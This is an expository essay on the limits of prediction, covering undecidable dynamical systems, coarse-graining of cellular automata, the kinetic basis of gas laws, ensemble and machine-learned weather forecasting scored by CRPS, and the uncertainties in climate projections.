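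In 2025 Miranda, Peralta-Salas and two co-authors did the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. Their steady flows, again in specially curved spaces, have a viscous term of zero, so friction does not disturb the computation. The undecidability concerns the path of a speck in a smooth, known flow, which is a separate question from whether solutions stay smooth. Also in 2025, Miranda and Isaac Ramos proved that a ball bouncing around a flat billiard table with suitably shaped walls can simulate any Turing machine.

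All these results require an exact initial condition. In Moore's encoding, knowing the start to six decimal places determines only the nearest 20 symbols on each side of the head, and a longer computation soon depends on the others. A real ball is even further from meeting this requirement, since quantum mechanics alone limits prediction to about 20 bounces in the pinball example. The halting problem is undecidable only because the number of steps is unlimited.

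Everett connects computational difficulty with chaos for questions with a time limit. Each question is whether any of 2ⁿ starting points, one for each string of n binary digits, lands in a target region after n steps. Trying every starting point takes exponential time. Everett proved that if every algorithm for some question of this kind takes exponential time, the system has positive topological entropy, meaning that the number of distinguishable paths grows exponentially with their length. Nobody has yet proved that any system has a question this hard, and doing so would prove that P ≠ NP.

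### What noise changes

For some simple deterministic systems, no program can compute the invariant measures, which give the share of time the system spends in each region of its possible states over the long run. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas proved in 2012 that adding a small random kick at every step makes these measures computable. For well-behaved noise of a fixed size, computing extra digits of precision also takes little additional time.

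A rough calculation shows why. If each kick is about a millionth of the system's width, it erases any information stored in finer detail. In three dimensions that leaves about 10¹⁸ distinguishable regions, enough to store about 60 binary digits. A Turing machine needs unlimited storage, so the system can no longer simulate every Turing machine. A forecaster can calculate the chance of moving from each region to every other, then solve for the share of time the system spends in each over the long run. With 10¹⁸ regions this calculation would be enormous, so a computable answer can still be impractical to obtain.

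The theorem covers systems with a fixed number of variables. It does not cover an endless grid of cells, which has room to store extra copies of its data. Péter Gács constructed a one-dimensional automaton that keeps computing under weak noise by correcting its own errors. Simple automata have less protection. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) combined three trivial rules in a repeating pattern of cells so that they imitate rule 110 exactly, using three cells for each of its cells and three steps for each of its steps. When he flipped cells at random, neighbouring regions fell out of step. By his estimate, keeping a stretch of 1,000 blocks free of such faults requires fewer than about 1.6 flips per ten million cells at each step.

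### Hard rules can have easy runs

A proof of universality or P-completeness concerns the hardest initial conditions, usually ones designed to contain a program, so other initial conditions may still be easy to predict. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* proves that predicting which cells Langton's ant will visit is P-complete, and that the same holds for a whole family of similar walkers. But the ant's run from a blank grid can be predicted with a shortcut, because it ends in a repeating cycle.

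*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes a similar mistake about rule 110. It argues that because the rule is universal, computing a cell requires simulating every step "without shortcuts". Rule 110 has no general shortcut like rule 90's, but proving this requires showing that the rule can imitate other computations efficiently, as well as that it is universal. The proof also doesn't apply to every starting row. If the first row is all white, for instance, every later row is white.

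In *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata*, Theyssier (2021) shows that a cellular automaton can be universal without being hard to predict in the short term, and hard to predict in the short term without being universal. In a freezing automaton, each cell can only move down a fixed ranking of states, as wood can burn to ash but not back. Some one-dimensional freezing automata can carry out any computation, so their ultimate fate is undecidable. But each cell changes only a few times, and a parallel computer can quickly predict any given number of steps. Theyssier also describes an automaton with the opposite properties, which runs a P-complete rule inside zones that shrink until they stop changing. Its next t steps are as hard to predict as those of any automaton, but its final state is easy to find.

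### Reusing repeated patterns

Even without a formula, a forecaster can sometimes avoid repeating work. Hashlife, an algorithm Bill Gosper published in 1984, does this for the Game of Life. A cell's next state depends only on itself and its immediate neighbours, so influence travels at most one cell per step. An 8 × 8 square therefore determines the contents of its central 4 × 4 square two steps later, whatever surrounds it. Likewise, a 1,024 × 1,024 square determines its central 512 × 512 square 256 steps later.

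Hashlife stores each result the first time it computes it. To advance a large square, it does the following:

1. Divide the square into nine overlapping squares of half the width, and advance the centre of each by half the required time.
2. Join the nine results into four overlapping squares, and advance their centres by the other half.
3. Join those four results to get the centre of the original square, and store it.

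Hashlife applies the same procedure to every smaller square whose result is not already in the store. If a pattern keeps producing the same pieces, the store soon contains nearly every result needed. Each doubling of the time then takes only a little more work, and a run of a billion steps can take about 30 doublings. On a disordered pattern few squares repeat, and Hashlife is usually slower than plain simulation. This is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, which allows large savings for many starting patterns but not for all. An observer may have to try Hashlife on a pattern to find out which kind it is.

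### A shortcut that needs a secret

Another kind of shortcut depends on a fact about the system that its behaviour does not readily reveal. Start with 2, square it repeatedly, and after each squaring keep only the remainder on division by a number N. After t squarings the result is 2^(2^t) mod N. For N = 77, ten squarings give:

| Squarings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
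| Remainder | 2 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 16 |

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the table. By Euler's theorem, 2 raised to the power (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, so multiples of 60 in the exponent make no difference. The exponent here is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

With such a small N, an observer would also notice that the remainders repeat every four squarings. If N is the product of two well-chosen 300-digit primes, the cycle is far too long to find by watching. Someone who doesn't know the primes then needs a billion steps to find the result of a billion squarings, as far as anyone knows, while someone who does needs a few thousand. Both know the rule and the starting value exactly. The person without the primes could test the sequence for years, find no regularity and wrongly conclude that it has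 no shortcut.

Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, published a puzzle of this kind in 1999. It required about 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to take 35 years to solve. He had chosen the two primes himself, so he could calculate the answer at once. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after spending about three and a half years doing all the squarings on an ordinary computer.

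## Predicting coarse features of irreducible systems

Solving Rivest's puzzle required one exact number, but most forecasts require much less precision. An engineer can find the pressure in a gas tank without knowing the position of every molecule. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed description with one that keeps only chosen large-scale features, and an irreducible system may have coarse features that are easy to predict.

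Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), looked for such features in the 256 elementary rules. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a projection P to give each block a single new colour. Let A be the original rule, and let B be a candidate rule for the row of blocks. B is a valid coarse-graining of A if, for every starting row a,

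P(Aᴺ(a)) = B(P(a)).

On the left, the forecaster runs the original rule for N steps and then simplifies the result. On the right, the forecaster simplifies the starting row and then runs B for one step. If the two results always agree, a forecaster who wants only the coarse picture can discard the detail at the start. B has 1/N as many cells to update and needs 1/N as many steps, and if B also has a shortcut, the forecaster saves far more computation.

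### From rule 146 to rule 128

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, and it may be irreducible. Its table is:

| Left, self, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 128 is much simpler. A cell is black at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are black now. Israeli and Goldenfeld took blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three were black. With this projection, three steps of rule 146 become one step of rule 128.

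Take the blocks 111, 111 and 110. Three steps of rule 146 give the new middle block:

```
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0
  1 1 1 1 1 1 0
    1 1 1 1 0
      1 1 0
```

The result, 110, contains a white cell, so the block counts as white. Simplifying first turns the three starting blocks into black, black and white, and rule 128 then makes the middle one white, which is the same result.

They agree for every other start too. Suppose three neighbouring cells are black after a step of rule 146. Each of them had the pattern 111, 100 or 001 before the step, and the patterns of adjacent cells overlap by two cells. If the first pattern was 001, the second would have to begin with 01, and no pattern that begins this way produces black. If the first was 100, the second must have been 001, and then the third would have to begin with 01. So the first pattern was 111, which forces the other two to be 111 as well,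 and five cells in a row were black. By the same argument, seven cells were black one step earlier and nine the step before that, so all three starting blocks were black.

Most projections fail this test. If a block instead takes the colour of the majority of its cells, 111 111 111 and 110 110 110 both simplify to three black blocks. But after three steps of rule 146, the middle block is 111 in the first case and 000 in the second, so no rule for the blocks can give the correct result for both.

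The reduction to rule 128 is exact and provides a shortcut, because a block is black after t coarse steps only if it and the t blocks on each side all started black. But for a random start, the forecast soon becomes uninformative. The chance that a given block is black is 1 in 512 after three steps of rule 146 and 1 in 32,768 after six. From then on the coarse picture is almost entirely white, so a forecaster learns only that solid black blocks are very rare.

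### Irrelevant and relevant detail

Israeli and Goldenfeld call a detail irrelevant if it has no lasting effect. Rule 146 has 64 possible blocks of six cells. In two pairs of these, the blocks differ only in ways that die out within a few steps, so merging each pair gives an automaton with 62 colours that captures all the long-run behaviour of rule 146 and is just as complicated. For rule 110, the same kind of merging removes 1,131 of the 4,096 possible blocks of 12 cells. The resulting automaton takes less computation to simulate but is no more predictable.

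The reduction to rule 128 discards relevant detail. Replacing one partly white block with another can change the fine pattern of rule 146 over an area that keeps growing, but every change stays inside blocks that count as white. A coarse-graining can turn a complicated rule into a simple one only by discarding such detail, and whether the loss matters depends on what the forecaster wants to know.

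### How much the count of 240 shows

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour-swapped forms. They suspected, but did not know, that these rules could also be coarse-grained using larger blocks than their computers could search.

A valid coarse-graining can reveal very little about a system. Israeli and Goldenfeld give an example, which they call trivial, using the universal rule 110. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so this sequence can appear only in the starting row. The coarse-graining labels that block 1 and every other five-cell block 0. After the first step, all the labels are 0 forever, and rule 0, which turns every cell white, predicts them perfectly.

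The same trick works for any rule that has a sequence it cannot produce. Wolfram states in *Surjectivity and injectivity* that only 30 of the 256 rules can produce every possible row, so the other 226 reduce trivially to rule 0. Of those 30, 14 already have exact shortcuts because they add some of the three cells modulo 2, as rule 90 does, or do so and then swap the colours. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain the remaining 16. Their count of 240 successes is therefore poor evidence that complicated rules usually have useful coarse descriptions, and individual cases such as rule 146 are better evidence.

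Israeli and Goldenfeld still conclude from rule 110 that an irreducible system can have predictable coarse features, and that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. Even a trivial example supports the first conclusion. The second requires coarse features that someone would want to predict, and their other examples come a little closer to providing them. One is a universal automaton with 14 colours, designed by Albert and Culik, whose coarse version tracks three kinds of persistent structure. But its designers had left part of the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in a way that made the reduction work. Their earlier paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), describes an automaton in which each cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow rule 110 and the digits follow rule 128, so only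 the digits are easy to predict.

They also conjecture that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. The update table for blocks of ten cells has about a billion entries, but all of them follow from the eight entries of the original rule, so the table has many regularities that a projection can use. Tests on random rules supported the conjecture, but there is no proof.

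Later searches used better algorithms. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, found that the share of elementary rules with a coarse-graining rises strongly with block size. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, looked for coarse-grainings of one elementary rule into another. Israeli and Goldenfeld had tried every projection onto two colours for blocks of up to four cells. Song and Grochow extended this to blocks of seven cells, which have about 3 × 10³⁸ projections. They covered all of these on a laptop by assigning colours one block at a time and abandoning each attempt at the first contradiction. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, many of them again to rule 0, all with blocks of five or six cells. The same 16 rules still have no known coarse-graining, but nobody has proved that none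 exists.

A search of this kind can show that a coarse-graining is valid, but not that it is informative. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney compared coarse-grainings by mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one pattern from another. Some valid coarse-grainings scored highly. The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 would score zero after the first step, because a row that is always white contains no information about the original pattern.

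### Why gases obey simple laws

Rule 184 is a model of traffic on a single lane. A black cell is a car, and it moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld found an exact coarse rule for blocks of two cells, coloured by whether they hold zero, one or two cars. Physicists more often settle for a law that is only approximately true at large scales. *Cellular Automata* (2026), a review, gives the usual form for a quantity that moves around but never appears or disappears, as cars do here:

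∂u/∂t + ∂J(u)/∂x = terms for gradual spreading,

where u is the density and J(u) is the flow. In light traffic under rule 184 every car moves at every step, so J = u. Once more than half the cells hold cars, the gaps limit the flow and J = 1 − u. A forecaster can use this law without knowing where any particular car is.

Gases are the most successful example. A molecule of air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions and hits another when their centres come within about 0.4 nanometres. By the formula for the pinball table, each collision multiplies an error in its predicted path by at least 350. An error of a billionth of a molecule's width therefore ruins the forecast within four collisions, in less than a billionth of a second. Yet the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of the gas obey pV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant.

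The pressure of a gas comes from a huge number of molecular impacts, and changing the paths of individual molecules hardly changes the total. Collisions also preserve the number of molecules, their total momentum and their total energy, while scrambling almost everything else. Each small region of the gas soon settles into a standard spread of molecular speeds that depends only on its density, average velocity and temperature. Many different kinds of molecule behave alike in this respect, and *The Ising model in our dimension and our times* (2022) gives this as part of the reason people took millennia to discover what matter is made of.

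Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, proved that a gas of colliding hard spheres obeys the equations of fluid motion in a suitable limit. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the first step derives the Boltzmann equation, which describes the statistics of the particles, from Newton's laws for single particles. The second derives the equations for a continuous fluid from the Boltzmann equation. Oscar Lanford had managed the first step in 1975, but only for very short times. The new proof works for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a well-behaved solution, and it helped Yu Deng win a Fields Medal in July 2026, according to the Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians* (2026).

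The theorem needs conditions that the coarse-graining of rule 146 does not. The spheres must become ever smaller and more numerous while the gas stays dilute, and they must start at random, almost independently of one another. Some starting states violate the coarse law. If a gas has spread from one corner to fill a box and someone reverses every velocity exactly, the molecules will all return to the corner. The theorem also describes a limit rather than a real gas. For molecules of ordinary size in a box one metre wide, the explicit bound in the proof covers at most a collision or two per molecule, whereas a molecule of air collides billions of times a second. The evidence that the gas law works well in practice comes from measurement.

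### When a coarser description does not help

Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, generalizes from gases to argue that irreducibility "reflects our failure to identify the relevant variables", and he calls Wolfram's message misleading. He gives rule 110 as the example of irreducibility and cites Israeli and Goldenfeld in reply to Wolfram. But the only simple description Israeli and Goldenfeld found for rule 110 is the trivial one, and they found none for rule 30. The right variables can restore prediction, as they do for gases, but the gas example doesn't show that such variables always exist.

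Even a very good coarse law can be chaotic. A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, and the fluid equations replace them with a density, a velocity and a temperature at each point. This removes the chaos of the molecular paths, but the equations also produce turbulence and storms, in which small errors grow and limit weather forecasts to about two weeks.

A coarse law can also be irreducible. Computer engineers treat the voltage on each wire of a chip as either 0 or 1, and they can ignore the motion of individual electrons because the chip is designed to keep the voltages for 0 and 1 distinct. This coarse-graining is about as reliable as any in physics. But if the chip is running rule 30, the 0s and 1s follow rule 30, so the forecaster still faces an irreducible system.

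Sometimes no coarse law exists, because two states with the same coarse description lead to different large-scale outcomes, as with the majority colouring of rule 146. In the turbulence model of Bandak and colleagues, the random motion of molecules determines what kilometre-wide eddies do after about 17 minutes. In Laskar and Gastineau's repeated simulations, even whether Mars hits the Earth or leaves the solar system depended on tiny changes to the starting conditions. A forecaster can still estimate probabilities in such cases.

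Repeated coarse-graining does not always simplify a system either. Physicists often replace blocks of particles with single, larger ones, work out how these interact, and repeat until the description stops changing. Watson, Onorati and Cubitt (2021), in *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows*, did this for a theoretical quantum material that Cubitt and two others designed in 2015 to contain a computation. A computer can carry out each round efficiently, and the description always ends in one of two forms, which correspond to different phases of the material. But no program can determine in general which form it will be, even from exact values of all the parameters. The descriptions of two almost identical versions can stay close for an uncomputably large number of rounds and then suddenly diverge. *More Really is Different* (2008) proves a similar result for many large-scale properties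 of an infinite grid of magnetic spins. Both results depend on the system being infinite. For a finite system, a computer could in principle work out the answer, although this might take far too long to be useful.

Sornette's advice to look for the right variables is still sensible, but there may be no general method for finding them. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) constructs a system whose possible coarse descriptions can all be listed in advance, and shows that no algorithm can determine which will become relevant as the system evolves.

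## Forecasting statistics: ensembles and climate projections

For many chaotic systems, the most useful coarse description is a set of probabilities. Nobody can predict the exact value at step 1,000 of a population that follows the logistic map at r = 4, because that would require knowing its starting value to about 300 decimal places. But from almost any starting value, the population spends one third of its time below 0.25, so a forecaster can give a one-in-three probability that it will be below 0.25 at step 1,000.

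The angle-doubling formula explains why the population is below 0.25 one third of the time. If we write x as sin²θ, each step doubles θ. If θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 180 degrees, the same is true after doubling it and subtracting 180 from any result above 180. The population is below 0.25 when sin θ is below one half, so θ must be under 30 degrees or over 150. Those angles make up 60 of the 180 degrees. For any threshold a, the share of time below it is (2/π) arcsin √a.

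This distribution is the map's invariant measure, meaning that a step of the map leaves it unchanged. Davies and Xiao (2024) proved in *Spectral theoretic characterisation of Markov chain convergence* that if the forecaster's uncertainty about the start is a reasonably smooth spread of values, the difference between the forecast distribution and the invariant measure shrinks at least as fast as 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of steps. A start measured to six decimals is therefore informative for about 20 steps. After that, the best forecast is the invariant measure, which is as accurate for step 1,000 as for step 50.

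### Two kinds of prediction

Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, divided climate prediction into two kinds. Predictions of the first kind start from the present state and forecast what follows, such as whether the coming winter will be colder than normal. Predictions of the second kind estimate how the climate's statistics would differ if outside conditions changed. His example was a doubling of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Predictions of the second kind do not depend on today's weather, so the growth of errors in today's weather does not limit how far ahead they can extend. They are conditional, though, so forecasting the actual future climate in his example would also require predicting the amount of carbon dioxide.

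Changing r in the logistic map corresponds to changing the carbon dioxide concentration in the climate. The map shows why the second kind of prediction can be hard. At r = 3.8 the population is chaotic, but at r = 3.83 almost every starting value leads to a cycle of three values, about 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. A forecaster with a perfect record of the statistics at 3.8 would not have predicted this cycle by extrapolating from them. Predicting how a system responds to a change requires a good model of the system, even when it doesn't require knowing the system's present state.

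### How an ensemble forecast works

Between the first few days, when one forecast may be good enough, and the long run, when only the statistics are left, forecasters use an ensemble. This is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states, whose differences show how uncertain the outcome is. The physics-based ensemble at ECMWF has 50 such members, plus one from the unaltered best estimate. It works roughly like this:

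1. ECMWF estimates the present state of the atmosphere several times over, each time adding random errors to the observations. ECMWF's *Ensemble of Data Assimilations (EDA)* explains that the soil moisture, sea temperature and sea ice vary too, and that the differences between the resulting estimates have the same statistics as the errors in a real one.
2. It adds disturbances chosen because they grow. ECMWF (2013) describes these "singular vectors" as the patterns that grow quickly over the first 48 hours. An atmospheric model has millions of variables, and 50 purely random disturbances could easily miss the few directions in which errors grow fastest.
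3. It runs the model from each start, randomly varying the uncertain parts of the model's formulas as well.
4. It counts. If 15 of the 50 members have rain in Paris on Saturday, the raw forecast is a 30% chance of rain.

An ensemble is useful only if its spread reflects the forecast's actual uncertainty. If reality behaves like one more member, it should lie about as far from the ensemble's average as the members do. *Flow-Dependent Reliability* (Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues, 2018) states the usual test, which is that over many start dates, the standard deviation of the members should match the root-mean-square error of their average. It found that ECMWF's ensemble now largely passes. ECMWF's comparison of its forecasts for 1996, 2005 and 2014 shows that the errors shrank and the match improved.

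An ensemble can pass this test and still misjudge the uncertainty on individual days. Suppose an ensemble's average forecast is typically wrong by 1 degree on calm days and by 3 degrees on stormy days, and that half the days are calm. The overall root-mean-square error is √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.2 degrees. An ensemble with a spread of 2.2 degrees every day would pass, but it would greatly overstate the uncertainty on calm days and understate it on stormy ones. Forecasters therefore also check calibration, which means that events given a 30% probability should occur about 30% of the time. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) gives calibration as another meaning of "reliability".

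But calibration is easy to get without any skill. Someone who at every step of the logistic map forecasts a one-third chance that the population will be below 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, even though they ignore all information about its present state.

### A score for probabilities

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) penalises both overconfidence and vagueness. For each temperature z, let F(z) be the share of members at or below z, and let H(z) be 0 below the temperature that occurred and 1 from there upwards. The score is the total squared difference between the two:

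CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − H(z))² dz.

Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 23 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 21:

| Temperature range | F | H | Squared difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 × 2 = 0.22 |
| 20 to 21 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 × 1 = 0.44 |
| 21 to 23 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 × 2 = 0.22 |

The score is 0.89 degrees, and lower is better. If all three members had forecast 20, the score would be 1, the same as the error of a single forecast of 20. If they had forecast 12, 20 and 29, it would be 2.22. Over many forecasts, giving the true probabilities produces the best expected score.

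The same number comes from taking the members' average distance from the outcome, here 2, and subtracting half the average distance between two members drawn at random, here 1.11. This puts small ensembles at a disadvantage, because the same member can be drawn twice, which makes the spread look too small. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) uses a "fair" version that averages only over pairs of different members, which lowers the score in the example to 0.33. This allows comparison between ensembles of different sizes.

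### Learned ensembles

Training a network on the CRPS instead of squared error forces it to produce a spread of outcomes rather than a blurred average. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) describes how ECMWF built a learned ensemble this way. The model takes in random numbers, so each run gives a different member. ECMWF did not use the fully fair score because it can fail to penalise a bad member. If two of three members are exactly right, the fair score is zero however wrong the third is.

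*GenCast* (2023) showed that the randomness inside a learned model can produce most of the spread an ensemble needs. Even when every member started from the same state, the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97% of the CRPS targets, though its spread was somewhat too small. GenCast can do this without reproducing the butterfly effect because a learned ensemble only has to learn during training how large errors usually become, not simulate how they grow.

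According to the ECMWF Newsletter, ECMWF has run its own learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, on a 31-kilometre grid since July 2025, alongside its physics-based ensemble, which uses a 9-kilometre grid. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports improvements of up to 25%, but worse forecasts high in the atmosphere, such as those of temperature at the 100-hectopascal level. A second version followed in May 2026.

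That upgrade was timed to a coming change in ECMWF's physics-based system, which produces the atmospheric states that learned models start from. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the old learned model's errors in surface temperature rose by up to 20% when it started from the new system's states, so they had to retrain it on examples of the new data. Learned forecasts therefore still depend on the physics-based system, even where they score better.

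The strongest results in 2026 come from Google. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 64-member ensemble that also uses satellite images and starts a new forecast every hour. Its CRPS for upper-air variables was about 5% better than its predecessor's, equivalent to about six hours of lead time. At weather stations left out of its training data, its short-range temperature forecasts scored up to 40% better than the physics-based ensemble's. In a live comparison from 1 July to 11 August 2026, it beat the new AIFS ENS by roughly 10% on upper-air variables in the first week. Its rain probabilities also matched observed frequencies better than those of earlier models, but its forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and size had too little spread, a problem that was worse than in its predecessor.

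The CRPS scores each place separately, so it doesn't measure whether a forecast captures how places vary together. If two towns each have a 10% chance of flooding, the chance that both flood could be anything from 0 to 10%, and an emergency planner needs to know that joint chance. Howard and Barnes (2026), in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, trained a machine-learning ensemble to forecast weekly sea level at eight stations on the US East Coast, 2 to 12 weeks ahead. The ensemble beat random draws from past years on the CRPS at every lead time, but did worse than those draws on a score that measures how the differences between stations behave.

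Howard and Barnes then repeated the test on Lorenz-96, a ring of 40 variables that meteorologists use as a toy atmosphere. The learned ensemble's skill on the patterns was 75% of its skill at single points, and more training data, up to the equivalent of 170 years, did not close the gap. An ensemble with the same spread, made by running the true equations, reached 91%. They conclude that learned models in general have this fault. That is a lot to infer from small networks and a toy system, and Rasp and colleagues describe the spatial patterns in Google's forecasts as largely realistic. Still, the results are a good reason to test the patterns separately.

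### A season ahead

Day-to-day weather is unpredictable after two or three weeks, but the ocean changes more slowly. Lorenz pointed out that if the statistics of the weather depend on the pattern of sea temperature, a forecaster gains some skill for as long as the sea temperature is predictable. The best-known case is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years and shifts rain and winds in many parts of the world. Forecasts of El Niño are typically useful about six months ahead, but they are less reliable if they span the northern spring, when a developing event is still weak.

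Even a perfect forecast of El Niño would improve most seasonal forecasts only a little. Suppose a region has a wet winter one year in three, but one year in two during El Niño. A forecaster can score each winter by the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if wet and 0 if dry, so lower scores are better. In El Niño winters, always forecasting one third gives an average score of (1/9 + 4/9)/2, or about 0.28, while forecasting one half gives 0.25. Although the second forecast will look no better than a coin toss in any single winter, an insurer or a reservoir manager could benefit from the improvement over many years.

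Models also drift towards their own average climate within weeks. Forecasters correct for this by comparing each long-range forecast with the model's average for that date and lead time, as *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) explains. The learned model *AIFS-CRPS* beat the physics-based ensemble on raw forecasts several weeks ahead, but was only competitive with it after this correction. Much of its advantage at that range therefore came from a more accurate average climate rather than better predictions of how the coming weeks would differ from that average.

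If reality behaves like one more member of an ensemble, the ensemble's average should correlate with reality about as well as it does with any single member. In some long-range ensembles, the average correlates better with reality, which meteorologists call the signal-to-noise paradox. Taken at face value, this means that the model has the right predictable signal but makes it too weak, so the real climate is more predictable than the model's spread suggests.

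The signal-to-noise paradox could also arise by chance. Roberts and Vitart (2024), in *Ensemble reliability and the signal-to-noise paradox in large-ensemble subseasonal forecasts*, point out that even a well-calibrated ensemble will sometimes show it in a limited sample. With 30 winters of data, a weak correlation has a sampling error of nearly 0.2, so if the ensemble mean had a correlation of 0.4 with reality and 0.2 with the members, that would be weak evidence of a real difference.

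### Three uncertainties in a climate projection

A climate projection is mostly a prediction of the second kind, and its uncertainty has three sources. Internal variability is the irregular warming and cooling that the atmosphere and ocean produce on their own, such as during El Niño. Researchers measure it by running one model many times with the same emissions and slightly different starting conditions. Model uncertainty is the difference between the averages of different models under the same emissions. Emissions uncertainty is the change in results when the same models run with different emissions.

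The importance of each source of uncertainty changes with the lead time. Over the next decade, internal variability can hide much of the trend, especially in a small region. By the end of the century, emissions matter most for the global average. In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gave best estimates of 1.4 °C of warming by 2081–2100 with very low emissions and 4.4 °C with very high ones. Model uncertainty is nearly as large, since the range for very high emissions was 3.3 to 5.7 °C. More observations and better models can narrow that range, but not the uncertainty about how much people will emit.

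### How past projections did

*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with observed temperatures through the end of 2017. According to NASA, 10 of the projections closely matched the observations.

A climate projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases or because it assumes the wrong emissions. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause. For example, a model might assume that forcing would rise by 0.5 watts per square metre per decade and project 0.25 °C of warming per decade. If forcing actually rose by 0.4, the model's ratio implies 0.2 °C of warming per decade,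 which is the fair figure to compare with observations. On this measure, they found 14 of the 17 projections consistent with observations.

This is good evidence that the models get the global response about right. The earliest projections are the most impressive, because global temperature had barely risen in the three decades before 1970, so the modelers could not have copied the warming trend from the record. None of the projections started from the actual weather or ocean conditions of its year, so whatever they got right was a prediction of the second kind. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons".

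The test is also easy in some ways. It covers only a single global average, and over a short period the observed trend is uncertain enough for a mediocre projection to pass.

Temperatures since 2017 have not shown that the models predict too much warming. In 2007 the IPCC projected about 0.2 °C of warming per decade for the next two decades. The nine years from 2016 to 2024 were about 0.3 °C warmer on average than the nine years before them. Some of the excess over the projection is internal variability, since the earlier period had several cool La Niña years and the later one ended with a strong El Niño, which has the opposite effect.

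### Rain in one region

Climate models project global temperature more reliably than rainfall in a particular region. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and models consistently reproduce this. But where the rain falls depends on the winds, and in many regions some models project more rainfall while others project less.

Internal variability is also much larger relative to the change. If a region's annual rainfall typically varies by 20% from year to year, a 20-year average still varies by 20/√20, or 4.5%, and the difference between two such averages varies by 6.3%. A true change of 5% could easily be undetectable after 40 years of measurements, or appear with the wrong sign. This makes regional projections hard to use and hard to test.

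### Events outside the record

Learned models are trained on a few decades of weather and may fail on weather that is more extreme. Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that three learned models that give single forecasts underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that their errors grew with the margin by which the record was broken. Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that this pattern would appear even if the models did not fail to extrapolate. Even a perfect forecast of the average outcome will be too low on days selected because they turned out extremely hot.

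A test of four learned ensembles on 2022 counted every day, including those when a record was forecast but did not fall. It used a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) that covers only temperatures beyond the local record for the month. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles scored 18 to 34% better than the physics-based one on record heat, and 55 to 62% better on heat more than two local standard deviations beyond the record.

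The second result is weaker than it looks, partly because it rests on only 28 observed cases, many of which may belong to the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times too often, so the learned ensembles gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. In the cases that occurred, three of the four did worse than the physics-based ensemble. When the researchers scored the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analyses instead of ERA5, the three models that had learned only from ERA5 generally lost their advantage at the edge of the heat record. The study does refute the general claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond local records. However, a local record may resemble weather from elsewhere in the model's training data, so a climate several degrees warmer would be a harder test.

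Physics-based models have a similar problem. Lorenz warned that an approximate formula fitted to present observations may become inaccurate outside their range. His example was a formula for how much sunlight the Earth reflects at a given temperature, fitted only to data from a warm period between ice ages.

### When the statistics themselves drift

An invariant measure exists only if the rules stay fixed, but the outside influences on the climate are changing. An average over the past 30 years describes the climate of about 15 years ago, so with warming of 0.2 °C per decade, it is 0.3 °C too low for today. Small shifts in an average can change the extremes a lot. If summer temperatures follow a bell curve, a summer at least two standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 44 years, but after the average rises by one standard deviation, a summer that hot occurs about once in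 six years.

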